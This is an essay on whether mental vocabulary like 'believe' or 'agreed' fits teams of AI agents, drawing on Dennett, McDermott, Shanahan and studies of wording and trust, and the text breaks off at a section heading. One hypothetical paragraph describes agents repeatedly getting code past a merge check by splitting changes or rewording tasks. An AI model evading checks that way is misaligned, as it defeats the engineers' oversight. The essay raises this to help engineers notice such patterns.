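# Describing groups of AI agents in terms of beliefs and goals: the risks and the uses

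## What an AI collective is and three ways to describe one

An AI collective is a system of several AI agents that builders or operators have set up to affect one another's work. The agents may divide up a programming job, for example, or search for different parts of an answer and pool what they find. Collectives vary widely in size. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for a feature of Anthropic's programming tool, recommends starting with three to five agents for most work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them.

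People who build and use these systems tend to describe them in everyday words for minds. They say that the team "believes" the bug is in the login code, that it "decided" to rewrite a module, or that its members "agreed". Philosophers call this folk-psychological vocabulary. The words are short and familiar, and using them often leads to good predictions. But people learned to use them for other people, who each have their own history and brain, and some of what is true of a human team may be false of a group of programs. Whether the words help or mislead depends a good deal on what we take them to describe.

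### From a language model to a team

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, producing prose or code one token at a time. Numbers called weights determine how the model computes the probabilities. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them, no matter who uses the model or why.

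An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context, which is the text it is working from. Many instances can share the same weights. Here, a model running on one continuing text counts as one instance, wherever the hardware is. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind* that an instance is not a particular machine, because a company may process successive turns of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, while a single processor works on many conversations at once.

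Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines an agent as a language model using tools in a loop. The model outputs a command as text, such as one to run a set of tests. Ordinary software around the model executes the command and adds the result to the model's context. The model then runs on the longer context and outputs another command, and the loop repeats until the model outputs a final answer.

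An agent usually becomes a "security reviewer" or a "test runner" through a role prompt, a passage of instructions near the start of its context. The job title in the prompt is a role label. In Claude Code, a programming tool, a role definition can also limit which tools the agent has and name a different model for it. If no model is named, new team members run on the same model as the lead by default, according to Anthropic. Two agents with different titles may therefore differ only by a few paragraphs of text. But agents in a group can also run on different models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes an arrangement in which an expensive model plans and a cheaper one carries out the tasks.

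The planner in that arrangement is an orchestrator, an agent that splits up a job, starts other agents, hands out the pieces and combines the results. Anthropic found that the orchestrator in early versions of its research system often gave instructions that were too short. When it asked for little more than research on the semiconductor shortage, one helper looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. None of them could see what the others were doing.

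Agents have no common memory unless someone builds one, and they affect each other only through channels. One channel is a message, which is text that software copies from one agent's output into another's context. A second is a shared file or database. Martin and colleagues gave their 1,000 agents a shared code repository and a database, where the agents recorded the tasks they had taken, what they had noticed and what they had finished. A third is a vote, in which several instances answer the same question and a few lines of code count the answers and pass on the most common one. Anything that does not go through a channel stays in the context where it started. For example, when a Claude Code lead starts a new teammate, the teammate receives a starting prompt and the project's general files, but not the lead's conversation history.

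### A planner, a coder and a reviewer

Suppose a small company wants to replace the password-reset feature on its website. An engineer there starts three instances of one model, each with a different role prompt. The planner talks to the engineer and writes a list of tasks in a shared file. The coder works through the list, editing the code and running tests. The reviewer, which has permission to read the code but not to change it, compares the coder's work with the task list and writes either "approve" or a list of corrections. When the word "approve" appears, a short script merges the new code into the live website.

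The engineer tells the planner that reset links already emailed to customers must keep working for a week. The planner leaves this out of the task list. The coder writes tidy code that cancels all the old links, the reviewer checks the code against the list and writes "approve", and the script merges the code. The planner then tells the engineer, "The team has agreed that the change is safe."

Nothing here is exotic. Still, it is surprisingly hard to say who believed what.

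### Dennett's three stances

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a system will do. His best-known example is a chess-playing computer, which he had already worked through in *Intentional Systems* (1971).

The physical stance predicts a system's behavior from its material make-up and the laws of physics. This always works in principle, but for the chess computer it would mean tracing electrical energy through the circuits until the machine printed its move, which involves too many variables for anyone to track. In practice, people use the physical stance on computers mainly when one isn't working, for example because it isn't plugged in.

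The design stance ignores what a system is made of and assumes that each part will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its settings, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. Likewise, someone who has the chess program can work out its reply to any move by following its instructions. This takes far less work than predicting from physics, but the prediction will fail if a part malfunctions. It also gets harder as designs grow, and Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict in this way.

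The opponent at the chessboard, who has neither the circuit diagram nor the code, can take the intentional stance. She treats the computer as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. For example, she predicts that it will not take her knight, because it "knows" that it would then lose a rook and it "wants" to keep the rook. A typical position has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, so the method greatly reduces the number of moves she has to consider, even when it cannot identify the one the computer will make.

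The design stance assumes that the machine works as designed, and the intentional stance also assumes that the design is good. The computer's opponent will predict badly if she is wrong about its goals or information, if she is worse than the computer at finding good moves, or if the program has a flaw. Dennett called such predictions "very precarious" and gave the programmers credit for how often they came true.

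He thought the same person could take the intentional stance to play against the machine, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it without contradicting herself, so no single stance was the correct one. He also thought that the calculation and its predictions were the same whether one talked about the computer's "beliefs and desires" or its "information-store and goal-specifications". A style guide alone therefore wouldn't stop people from using the intentional stance. An engineer who removes "wants" from every report, but still reasons about what the system's objective would lead it to do next, is still using that stance.

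All three stances apply to the password-reset team. The physical stance is useful for understanding failures that nobody could predict from the agents' prompts or goals, though nobody will use it to predict the reviewer's next word from the voltages in the chips. When Martin and colleagues ran their agents on one shared machine, the machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the runs at that size had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

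The design stance works very well for the software around the model. We can predict that the script will merge the code if and only if the word "approve" appears, and that the reviewer will not alter the code, because it has no tool for doing so. These predictions take little effort and are about as reliable as predictions about software ever are. The design stance is much less useful for predicting what the reviewer will write, because nobody designed the weights part by part, as people design an alarm clock. A prompt that asks for a careful review is some evidence, but not very strong evidence, that a careful review will follow. Anthropic reports that small changes to the lead agent in its research system can change the helpers' behaviour in ways its engineers could not predict.

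Dennett's rule of thumb for the intentional stance is to attribute to a system all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience so far has made available. For an instance, that experience is roughly its context, plus whatever training left in the weights. The planner therefore knows about the old links but the coder and reviewer do not, so we would correctly expect the new code to break them. If we treat the team as a single agent, the same rule wrongly predicts that the links will keep working, because somebody told the team about them and the team wants to satisfy the engineer. The error comes from the choice of what to treat as the agent, which the three stances do not settle in advance.

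### "The AI decided"

Suppose the engineer finds the broken links and tells her manager that "the AI decided to ship it". She could mean at least four things.

She could be talking about the weights, in which case her claim is that any instance of the model, given a similar task list and similar code, will tend to approve. One could test this by running many fresh instances, and if it held up, everyone using the model would have reason to care. Beckmann and Butlin describe some reasons philosophers have given for doubting that beliefs should be attributed to the weights. Weights do not change during a conversation, and the same weights produce very different behaviour in different contexts, so it is hard to find one coherent set of beliefs that fits it all.

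Or she could mean one instance, the reviewer that ran that afternoon with that text in front of it. The evidence is then the transcript. Many philosophers who write about this prefer something near this level. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people talk to a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs", a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Jonathan Birch objects that a conversation lacks even that much unity, because little more than the transcript connects one step of the computation with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each new token also draws directly on stored results from the earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the computation at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers,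 for each of 100 earlier positions).

If they are right, an instance and a team differ mechanically, because the links run within one context. The coder and the reviewer have the same weights, but ordinarily only text passes between them, so Birch's description of a single conversation fits the team better than it fits a conversation.

The third candidate is a role. "The reviewer approved it" can be true in the way that "the treasurer signed it" is true, whoever happens to be treasurer that year. Roles and instances come apart in practice. If a teammate stops after an error, Anthropic suggests starting a replacement to continue the work, which gives the same role a new instance. The reverse also happens. Claude Code can bring a stopped teammate back with its saved conversation but without its role's instructions and tools, if the role definition came from a project folder that the user has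 not marked as trusted. (Whether a role is also a character that the model plays, and whether beliefs could belong to such a character, is a separate dispute.)

Finally, she could mean the whole group of three instances, a task list and a script. The planner's omission, the coder's edits and the reviewer's "approve" together put the bad code on the website, and no member's transcript contains a decision to break the links. To find out how it happened, she has to look at what passed through the channels and what did not. The script, which is not a language model, merged the code.

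These readings call for different repairs. If the problem is in the weights, the company should perhaps change models; if it was in that one instance, running the review again may be enough. A badly written role prompt needs rewriting. If the problem is in the group, the easiest fix is probably to copy the engineer's instructions into the file that the reviewer reads, and a better reviewer model might have changed nothing.

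### Beliefs and intentions as engineering terms

Engineers were applying these words to machines, with some care, long before language models existed. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, held in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. He was willing to say that a thermostat has beliefs, but he wanted to ascribe each mental quality separately, on its own evidence. He refused to bundle them into a "mind" because the machines of his day had few such qualities, and different machines had different ones.

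McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs to a program could be useful even to someone who had its complete listing. The program's state at a given moment may be hard to observe directly, and a full simulation might be a billion times too slow. A programmer can also first diagnose a fault as a false belief, then look for where the program stores that belief. McCarthy also warned that when people ascribe mental structure to humans "or goals to society", the description is always highly incomplete, and nobody can fully predict behaviour at that level from laws at that level. This warning fits collectives well. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), his notes on an early version of Dennett's essay, he argued that words like "belief" have meaning only within approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to discard them because their application is unclear in some conceivable cases.

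Later engineers built these words into their programs. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes a belief-desire-intention architecture, in which each word names a component. Beliefs are the part of the system that holds information about the likely state of the world, which can be as simple as a variable or a database. Desires are the objectives or the priorities among them. Intentions are the course of action the system has currently chosen. The paper's main example is an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. It has beliefs about the wind, and desires to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and use the runway as much as possible. It may not be able to achieve all of these together. It also needs intentions, because the wind can change while it is calculating. Working out a new plan at every step would take too long, and following the old one regardless might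 fail, so the system stores its plan and reconsiders it only when something significant changes.

In a system like that, a programmer can check the claim "it intends to land the first aircraft at 19:00" by inspecting the system. The password-reset team has only rough equivalents. Its task list resembles a stored intention and could be called one, but no mechanism forces the coder's output to follow it. The list may also be out of date, as Anthropic warns that teammates in Claude Code sometimes fail to mark finished tasks as completed. So people who say that such a team believes or intends something are mostly using Dennett's looser sense, in which the test is how well the description predicts behavior.

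### Two ways to get it wrong

Overattribution means crediting a system with mental states, abilities or unity that the evidence does not support. Dennett's extreme example is a lectern, which could be described as believing it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to remain there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but the beliefs and desires add nothing because everybody already knew it would.

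It is easy to overestimate how separate the agents in a group are, or how united. In Claude Code, a teammate that has to plan before it acts sends the lead a request for approval when the plan is ready. The software grants the request automatically, and the lead never looks at the plan. Someone who reads "plan approved by lead" in a log will naturally suppose that a second agent reviewed it. Anthropic also found that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent on its internal research test. That gain may owe less to teamwork than it seems, because in Anthropic's analysis of a different test, the amount of text the agents processed accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance.

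Underattribution means failing to credit a system with a goal or ability that the evidence supports. Dennett illustrates this with Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. They never need to think of him as wanting anything. Yet they miss something real, because he could have placed the order in many other ways, or another broker could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. Only someone who sees it as an order to buy will see what all those possible movements have in common. Dennett holds that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that how well it works on a given system is an objective fact.

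An engineer can be in the Martians' position with her own agents. Suppose the password-reset team runs for a month, and whenever a check holds up a merge, the code gets merged by some other route. One week the coder splits the change into pieces too small to trigger the check, and the next week the planner rewords the task so that the check no longer applies. Each episode can be explained by one prompt and one context, but an engineer who stops there will close off one route at a time and be surprised by the next. A few episodes would not show that the group has a goal of its own, but an engineer who refuses on principle to ask what the team is trying to do will not collect the evidence either way. She may also trust the word "approve" far too much, and so make both mistakes about the same three agents.

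## The case that mental words make people credit AI teams with too much

The planner told the engineer that the agents agreed the password-reset change was safe. If three colleagues had told her this, each would presumably have thought about it and could have objected, so the second and third opinions would have made the first more trustworthy. But only one agent had checked the code, and it did so against a task list that left out the condition she cared about most.

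People who warn against mental words think that mistakes like this are common and that the words encourage them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Mental words license inferences. Someone who accepts that a group "agreed" or "knows" may conclude further things from it.
2. AI collectives often lack whatever makes those conclusions true of people.
3. Hearers draw the conclusions anyway.
4. Acting on the conclusions does harm.

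The argument depends on four claims that need different kinds of support. The first, about what a mental word lets people conclude, is mostly about meaning. The second, about whether a particular AI collective has what would make that conclusion true, is empirical and often easy to check, because an engineer can read the prompts and the logs. The third, that hearers draw the conclusion, is about psychology and can't be settled by thinking about language models. The fourth, that this causes harm, is also empirical, and depends on what people would have done if they had heard a plainer description. The third claim has the weakest support, and the argument fails without it.

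### What the words let people conclude

If someone says that the reviewer "believes" the new code is safe, a listener who takes the word in its ordinary sense may expect the reviewer to give the same answer to a reworded question, to object if another agent contradicts it, and to have some reason for its view. "Decided" implies that there were alternatives. "Agreed" implies at least two parties who each had a view and could have disagreed.

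Some human-sounding words imply less about a machine's mind than others. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) sorts such words into four kinds: those that present a machine as a thinker (know, believe, decide), as an agent (collect, monitor, choose), as something biological (neurons, synapses) or as a communicator (ask, tell). The kinds overlap, and some are riskier than others. Saying that a program "collects" records is less risky because the program really does collect them. Grammar may also play a part. In a literature review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" the verb puts the program in the position of a speaker. They think this could strengthen the habit of seeing a mind in the program, though it may not cause it.

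So the premise holds for these words in their ordinary sense, but a listener can draw far fewer conclusions from them in Dennett's looser, predictive sense. How strongly the premise supports the warning depends on which sense listeners have in mind.

### McDermott's complaint about UNDERSTAND

Complaints of this kind are much older than language models. The AI researcher Drew McDermott made a famous one in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), a short, funny paper about bad habits in his field. According to Ireson-Paine's later summary with the same title, McDermott admitted to having these habits himself.

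Some programmers named parts of a program after the abilities they hoped those parts would have. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics". He wrote, in a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces from an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, that a researcher who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" until he proves otherwise, and may mislead a lot of people, himself most of all. McDermott advised the researcher to call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he could convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

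The same test works on a program's stored facts. A program that contains IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) appears to know something about happiness. Renaming one symbol gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought looked much more dubious. An essay on the website Read the Sequences replaces every name, and then nobody can tell whether G1071(G1072, G1073) is about happiness or hamburgers.

For the password-reset team, "The planner and the reviewer agreed that the change was safe" becomes something like "G3 output 'approve' after comparing the code with a file that G1 had written, and G1 then output a sentence containing 'agreed'". The new wording is awkward, but it keeps everything that the log supports. It also makes it much easier to see that G3 worked from G1's file, so its approval was not an independent check against what the engineer had asked for.

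The test does not show that the original word was wrong. McDermott wanted programmers to prove that G0034 deserved its old name, and some programs will pass. His computer would have run the loop the same way under either name, but a current agent may behave differently if an engineer changes "reviewer" to "G0034" in its prompt, because the model computes its output from that text. A job title in a prompt can therefore affect what an agent does as well as describe it, though how much the title shows about competence is a separate question. An engineer who wants to run McDermott's test should rename the agents in her report and leave the prompts unchanged.

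McDermott also mocked an assumption relevant to AI teams, that all of a program's problems would go away if its modules could talk to one another in natural language. Looking back 33 years later, Ireson-Paine suspected that far fewer people were making this mistake than in 1976. Engineers have since built many systems whose modules talk to one another in English.

### Borrowed terms in multi-agent research

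Computer scientists studied multi-agent systems for decades before anyone built one out of language models, and they developed their own definitions of terms like "agent", "cooperation" and "communication". In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue that people who now build groups of language models have adopted these terms without much of their substance. In their slides, they call this "A Misappropriation of Terminology".

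In the older field of multi-agent systems, an intelligent agent has to be reactive (it responds to changes around it), proactive (it takes the initiative) and social (it can work out what other agents are after, negotiate with them and get their help when it needs it). La Malfa and colleagues grant that language models are reactive and proactive. They doubt that the models are social, because developers mostly train a model on its own to respond to a user, not to deal with other agents. The people who build a team write each agent's role into a prompt, and an orchestrator or a fixed workflow passes one agent's output to the next. La Malfa and colleagues say that several systems amount to a majority vote. A statement that "the agents cooperated" may therefore describe only the workflow.

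They make a similar point about communication. Older systems often used structured languages such as KQML, which let a program state its beliefs and commitments in a standard form. Agents built on language models mostly send each other ordinary prose, in which "a car is coming" might be information or a warning to get out of the road. An observer who writes that one agent "warned" or "promised" another has often chosen one reading of an ambiguous message.

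La Malfa and colleagues also surveyed the literature and found only 22 works from 2022 to 2025 that explicitly modelled or discussed agents running asynchronously, meaning that each acts without waiting for a turn. For comparison, they cite a list of more than 1,400 articles on groups of language models. They also looked at more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, which is behaviour that a whole system has but its parts on their own do not. Only a few defined a clear way of measuring it, and most instead described the most notable episodes.

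This is good evidence that, in research up to early 2025, the words implied more than the systems had. It is weaker evidence about the systems companies run now. Some of it concerns earlier models' trouble working out what others believe, and Martin and colleagues' agents, with their shared database, look closer to what La Malfa and colleagues were asking for. La Malfa and colleagues also give the main reply to their own view, which is that orchestrators and simple workflows are enough to build complex systems. That may well be right, but it addresses only performance, and a majority vote can be an excellent way to get correct answers and still be a poor example of agreement. The premise that AI collectives *often* lack what the words imply seems safe, but nobody can apply it to a particular team without looking at how that team works.

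 In plainer terms, it is true of many teams, and an engineer still has to check whether it is true of hers.

### Four slips that groups invite

Mental words can mislead people about a single program, but some mistakes arise only when people use these words for groups. This section separates four of these mistakes because a different fact shows each one to be wrong.

In the slip *from member to group*, people credit the whole team with what one member has. Suppose a hospital uses five agents to prepare discharge letters, and only one can open the allergy records. If that agent reads that a patient is allergic to penicillin, the agent that writes the list of medicines has that information only if some channel carried it into its context. People might still naturally say that the team knows about the allergy.

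People can also slip in the other direction, from what the group appears to hold to what each member holds. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes simulated discussions, usually among 20 agents, in which 80 per cent of the agents had prompts giving them a "private belief" against the policy under discussion. It reports conformity rates of 55 to 65 per cent with GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, in groups of 10 to 40. Someone who read the discussion and assumed that each agent's prompt matched its public statements would often be wrong. McDermott's test is useful here too, because the "private belief" is a labelled line in a prompt. The same prompt gave the agent the goal of sharing its thoughts "while fitting in", so we could also describe the conformity as following instructions.

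Inferring an agent's function from its name repeats the mistake McDermott originally identified with program loops. La Malfa and colleagues mention Camel, a system in which two language models with different roles work through a task together. Its developers noticed that the models sometimes swapped roles by accident, though a diagram of the system would still have shown the roles they were assigned.

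Finally, people may go *from number of agents to independence*, and treat five agents that say the same thing as five separate pieces of evidence. For one experiment, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, wrote a single set of arguments and had either one agent present all of it or several agents take turns. Five agents reading from one list provide exactly as much evidence as one agent reading the whole list. (Copies of one model that agree raise the same problem in a less obvious form.)

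People make all four mistakes about human teams too. But the mistakes probably do less harm there, because human colleagues remember what they learned in earlier meetings and bring different experiences to a question.

### Experiments on wording

Inie and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether human-sounding descriptions raise trust. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advisers or two drone systems, and wrote two short pitches for each product, one with human-sounding language and one without. The 954 participants saw pairs in which one product, chosen at random, had the human-sounding pitch and the other did not. They picked the product they would trust more or the one they thought would give better output.

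The wording made almost no difference overall. Across two studies, people asked about their own trust chose the human-sounding description 2,544 times (51 per cent) and the plain one 2,441 times. If we treat the choices as independent (they aren't quite, because most people made eight), the true share for the human-sounding description is probably between about 49.6 and 52.4 per cent, so any general effect on this measure is small.

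In one apparent exception, people in the first study chose descriptions with thinking words 56.5 per cent of the time. Inie and colleagues then switched which products each kind of wording described, and in the second study the figure fell to 49.8 per cent. The recommender systems and personal assistants previously described with thinking words were now described with agency words, and people still chose the human-sounding versions about 55 per cent of the time. The preference therefore seems to have come more from those products than from words like "believe".

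This counts against a simple version of the warning, on which any mental word makes any product seem more trustworthy. It counts less strongly against the version about AI teams, because the participants chose between imaginary products, each a single system, that they never used, and nobody asked them what they inferred from a word. Someone could trust two products equally and still infer from the wording that one of them had checked its answer twice.

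In a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, which Freire and colleagues summarise, people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice. People who credited it with more emotion and feeling were, if anything, slightly less likely to. So crediting AI with too much competence may be a bigger worry than crediting it with too much inner life. But the study measured people's existing opinions of ChatGPT and did not change them, so useful advice may have led people to think highly of ChatGPT, rather than their high opinion leading them to take the advice.

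### Experiments on numbers

Song and colleagues had 93 participants (94 elsewhere in the paper) discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, which the participants knew were AI. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other.

People who talked to three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.509 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who heard the same arguments from one agent moved 0.161 points away from it. The shift with five agents did not differ significantly from the shift with one. Song and colleagues suggest that people felt the five agents were trying to pressure them, and that some resisted. On one of the two topics, the number of agents had no detectable effect on opinion.

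They also asked people why they had been influenced, with one set of questions about informational influence (accepting what others say as evidence) and another about normative influence (going along with others to fit in). Reported informational influence did not differ significantly between the groups, but reported normative influence was significantly higher with five agents than with one. On a seven-point scale, it averaged 3.8 against 3.1 on the first topic and 3.7 against 2.9 on the second. One participant compared the five agents to a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI".

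With only about 31 people per condition, I would not lean hard on any one of these numbers.

With groups this small, the differences between them could be due to chance. Age could also have played a part, since the people who met five agents were about 32 on average, while those in the other groups averaged 38 or 39. Within the five-agent group, younger people reported more pressure on the first topic. At the rate Song and colleagues estimated for this effect, the age gap could account for roughly a third of the difference between groups on that topic.

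The experiment also did not cleanly separate the effect of the number of agents from the effect of the words people heard. One participant remembered a closing message like "Bella, Cody and Nathan all agree", which briefly made them feel like an outsider. Another said that the host, an extra agent that ran the discussion, had emphasized the others' agreement. A host can report agreement among agents only when there are several of them. Some of the effect may therefore have come from the word "agree", as we would expect if the warning is right, but we can't determine how much from this design.

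Two other studies give mixed evidence on how readily people follow machines. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and language-model agents exchanged descriptions in pairs over 40 rounds. People were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they took to be AI, which suggests some built-in caution, but this reluctance shrank when agents made up a large share of the group. Inie and colleagues also cite an experiment by Vollmer and others in which children aged seven to nine tended to repeat the wrong answers of a unanimous group of robots on a simple visual task. That experiment used physical robots and young children, so its result may not apply to an engineer reading a log.

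### The experiment that would test the warning

Inie and colleagues varied the words but used single products, while Song and colleagues used several agents without varying the description. To test whether mental words make people credit AI teams with too much, researchers would have to keep a team's behaviour fixed and change only how they describe the team to people.

In *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026) built a platform that does this for one simulated robot. When the robot drives to a bookshelf, for example, a language model can explain the same trip in terms of beliefs and intentions, goals and functions, or low-level operations. Researchers could do the same with the password-reset log. Half the participants would read that "the team agreed the change was safe", and the other half that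 one instance output "approve" after comparing the code with another instance's list. All participants would then estimate the chance that the old links still work. None of the experiments described here did this with an AI collective.

They also leave out an important comparison with human groups. Song and colleagues draw on earlier research in which people treat agreement among humans as a sign that a view is correct. That research is about influence, and it does not measure how readily people ascribe beliefs or intentions to a human committee, or whether they then assume that every member shares them. Without that measurement, we can't say whether "the team believes" misleads people about AI teams in particular or whether people understand any group noun that way.

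### Harm, and who gets the blame

Relying on a wrong answer from an AI system hurts people's performance. Freire and colleagues describe three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant on reasoning puzzles. Accurate advice raised their scores, while faulty advice pushed their scores below those of people with no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers. Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-sounding language caused any of this, so their results support only the last step of the warning, from misplaced reliance to harm, and not the earlier step from words to reliance.

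There is some evidence that wording also affects whom people blame for harm. According to Freire and colleagues, Petersen and Almor found that people divided responsibility for harm between an AI system and its creators differently depending on whether the system was described as an agent or as an instrument. The finding was about AI systems in general, not about several agents described as a team.

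Saying "the team decided" could draw blame away from people. If the engineer's manager hears that the AI team decided to ship the broken code, he may ask what is wrong with the agents. If he hears that a script merged the code as soon as one agent output "approve", he will probably ask who wrote the script. The first description spreads the fault over three agents, which nobody can discipline, so no single human choice stands out. But people also call the engineers "the team", and a manager who hears it that way might blame the humans more. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that Petersen and Almor's result does not settle.

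### The reply that nobody means it literally

Many people will find this concern exaggerated. Drivers say that a car doesn't want to start, and nobody takes them literally. An engineer who says that her agents "agreed" may just be avoiding a longer explanation of scripts and prompts. Even Freire and colleagues, who worry a great deal about this kind of language, accept mental terms as useful shorthand when speakers make the terms' scope clear and distinguish comparisons of function from claims about underlying capacities.

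The experiments give the reply some support. Human-sounding pitches did not generally win over the people in Inie and colleagues' studies. In Song and colleagues' experiment, when agents argued against a participant's view, 10 of 31 people found one agent's arguments convincing, compared with 9 of 33 with three agents and 11 of 30 with five. Song and colleagues think people may see AI agents as running on the same underlying system, and so treat their agreement as repetition, though they would take agreement among humans as confirmation. If so, these participants avoided, without any help, the mistake of assuming that several agents are independent of one another.

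Yet three agents still shifted people's opinions more than one did. Apparently, people can feel social pressure from agents without believing that the agents have minds or that their agreement is evidence, so a person can hear "they all agree", not take it literally, and still give way. This weakens the reply, but it is also a problem for the warning. If the pressure comes from being outnumbered, correcting people's beliefs about what the agents are, for instance with a disclaimer, might not remove it.

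People also pass shorthand on to readers who can't expand it. The engineer can turn "the team agreed" into a list of which agent read which file, because she set up the files, but her manager can't, and neither can the customer who reads his email. Even the person who coined the phrase may lose track of what it stood for, which is why McDermott thought programmers were the most likely to be misled by their own labels. After a month of reading "approved by reviewer" in the log, the engineer may forget that the reviewer never saw her instructions.

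## Describing language models as playing roles or simulating characters

An engineer who accepts the warning about mental words may still want to use them, because a report is awkward to write using only sentences like "G3 output 'approve'". One popular compromise is to apply the words to a character that the model plays. On this view, when the reviewer in the password-reset team writes "I'm confident that this change is safe", the confidence belongs to a careful reviewer whom the model is playing, much as Othello's jealousy belongs to Othello and not to the actor.

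One form of the compromise describes a language model as role-playing a character, and attributes beliefs and goals to that character. The other describes the model as a simulator that generates many possible characters and is none of them. People developed both descriptions with a single chatbot in mind, when models had much less training than those in use now.

### Shanahan on knowing and believing

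In *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan laid the groundwork for describing language models as playing roles. He distinguished the bare model, which only predicts the next token, from the system that people build around it. When a model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", Shanahan held, it is really answering the question of which words are likely to come next, given the text that people write. The same process continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". He thought that only the people using the model could tell that the first continuation states a fact and the second completes a nursery rhyme.

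He therefore called it a category mistake to treat the bare model's ability to predict likely words as knowledge of the world. He thought it was legitimate to ask whether a whole chatbot has beliefs, but concluded that the simple chatbots of 2022 did not, because they could not check a statement against the world and change their answer.

We can still say that a bare model "encodes" or "stores" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. We can also say that a chatbot "knows" Burundi is south of Rwanda, just as we say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. This is Dennett's intentional stance, and Shanahan did not object to it as long as everyone understood it as shorthand.

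Some readers took Shanahan to mean that language models are just next-word predictors and so can never have beliefs. He rejected that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024). His claim was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it originally applies to situations like one in which someone checks whether a pot is full of water and acts on what they find. A chatbot with no tools can't check the pot. A system that takes in images, runs code or controls a robot comes closer to this kind of situation, and the closer it comes, the less caution is needed in using the word.

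Agents in 2026 are some way up that ladder. The coder in the password-reset team runs a test, reads the result and rewrites the code if the test fails, so "it believes the test passes" is fairly natural to say. The reviewer only compares one text with another. By Shanahan's standard, "believes" may therefore suit one instance of a model better than another, because they can find out different things.

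### Twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, looked for a way to use mental words more freely. In their account, a developer turns a bare model into a chatbot by putting hidden text before the conversation. This text describes a helpful assistant, perhaps with some sample dialogue, and the model continues it as such a character plausibly would. Whatever the user and chatbot write next becomes part of the description, so the character can change. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told others that it loved them. Shanahan and colleagues explain this as the model playing familiar parts that are common in its training text, such as the rejected lover or the rogue AI.

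"Role play with large language models" argues that a chatbot is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied one part in advance, and uses the game of twenty questions to show why. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks it yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick something, perhaps a teapot, and stick to it. The chatbot instead generates each answer to fit its earlier answers, without having picked an object, and when the person gives up, it names one that fits them all.

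If the user has the system generate its last reply again from exactly the same conversation, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits every earlier answer. This would not happen if the system had settled on a teapot at the start.

Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot's character is like the object in the game. Many characters fit the text so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out. They call a simulated character a simulacrum, and the range of candidates, weighted by probability, a superposition. They also point out that a chatbot could easily commit to an object by writing it down in hidden notes. Many agents now keep such notes, so the game shows what happens without a record rather than a permanent limit.

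Regenerating a reply also helps to distinguish kinds of false statement. If the chatbot is making something up, its answers will vary a lot. If it is playing an honest character but its weights contain outdated information, the answers will stay much the same. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model trained before the end of 2022 that names France as the football world champions. A chatbot playing a liar may also give a steady answer, but it has to tell people different things depending on what they already know. Someone who approaches a dishonest car-selling bot as two different buyers can catch it lying. An engineer could use these tests on the reviewer without deciding whether it has beliefs.

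### The simulator and its characters

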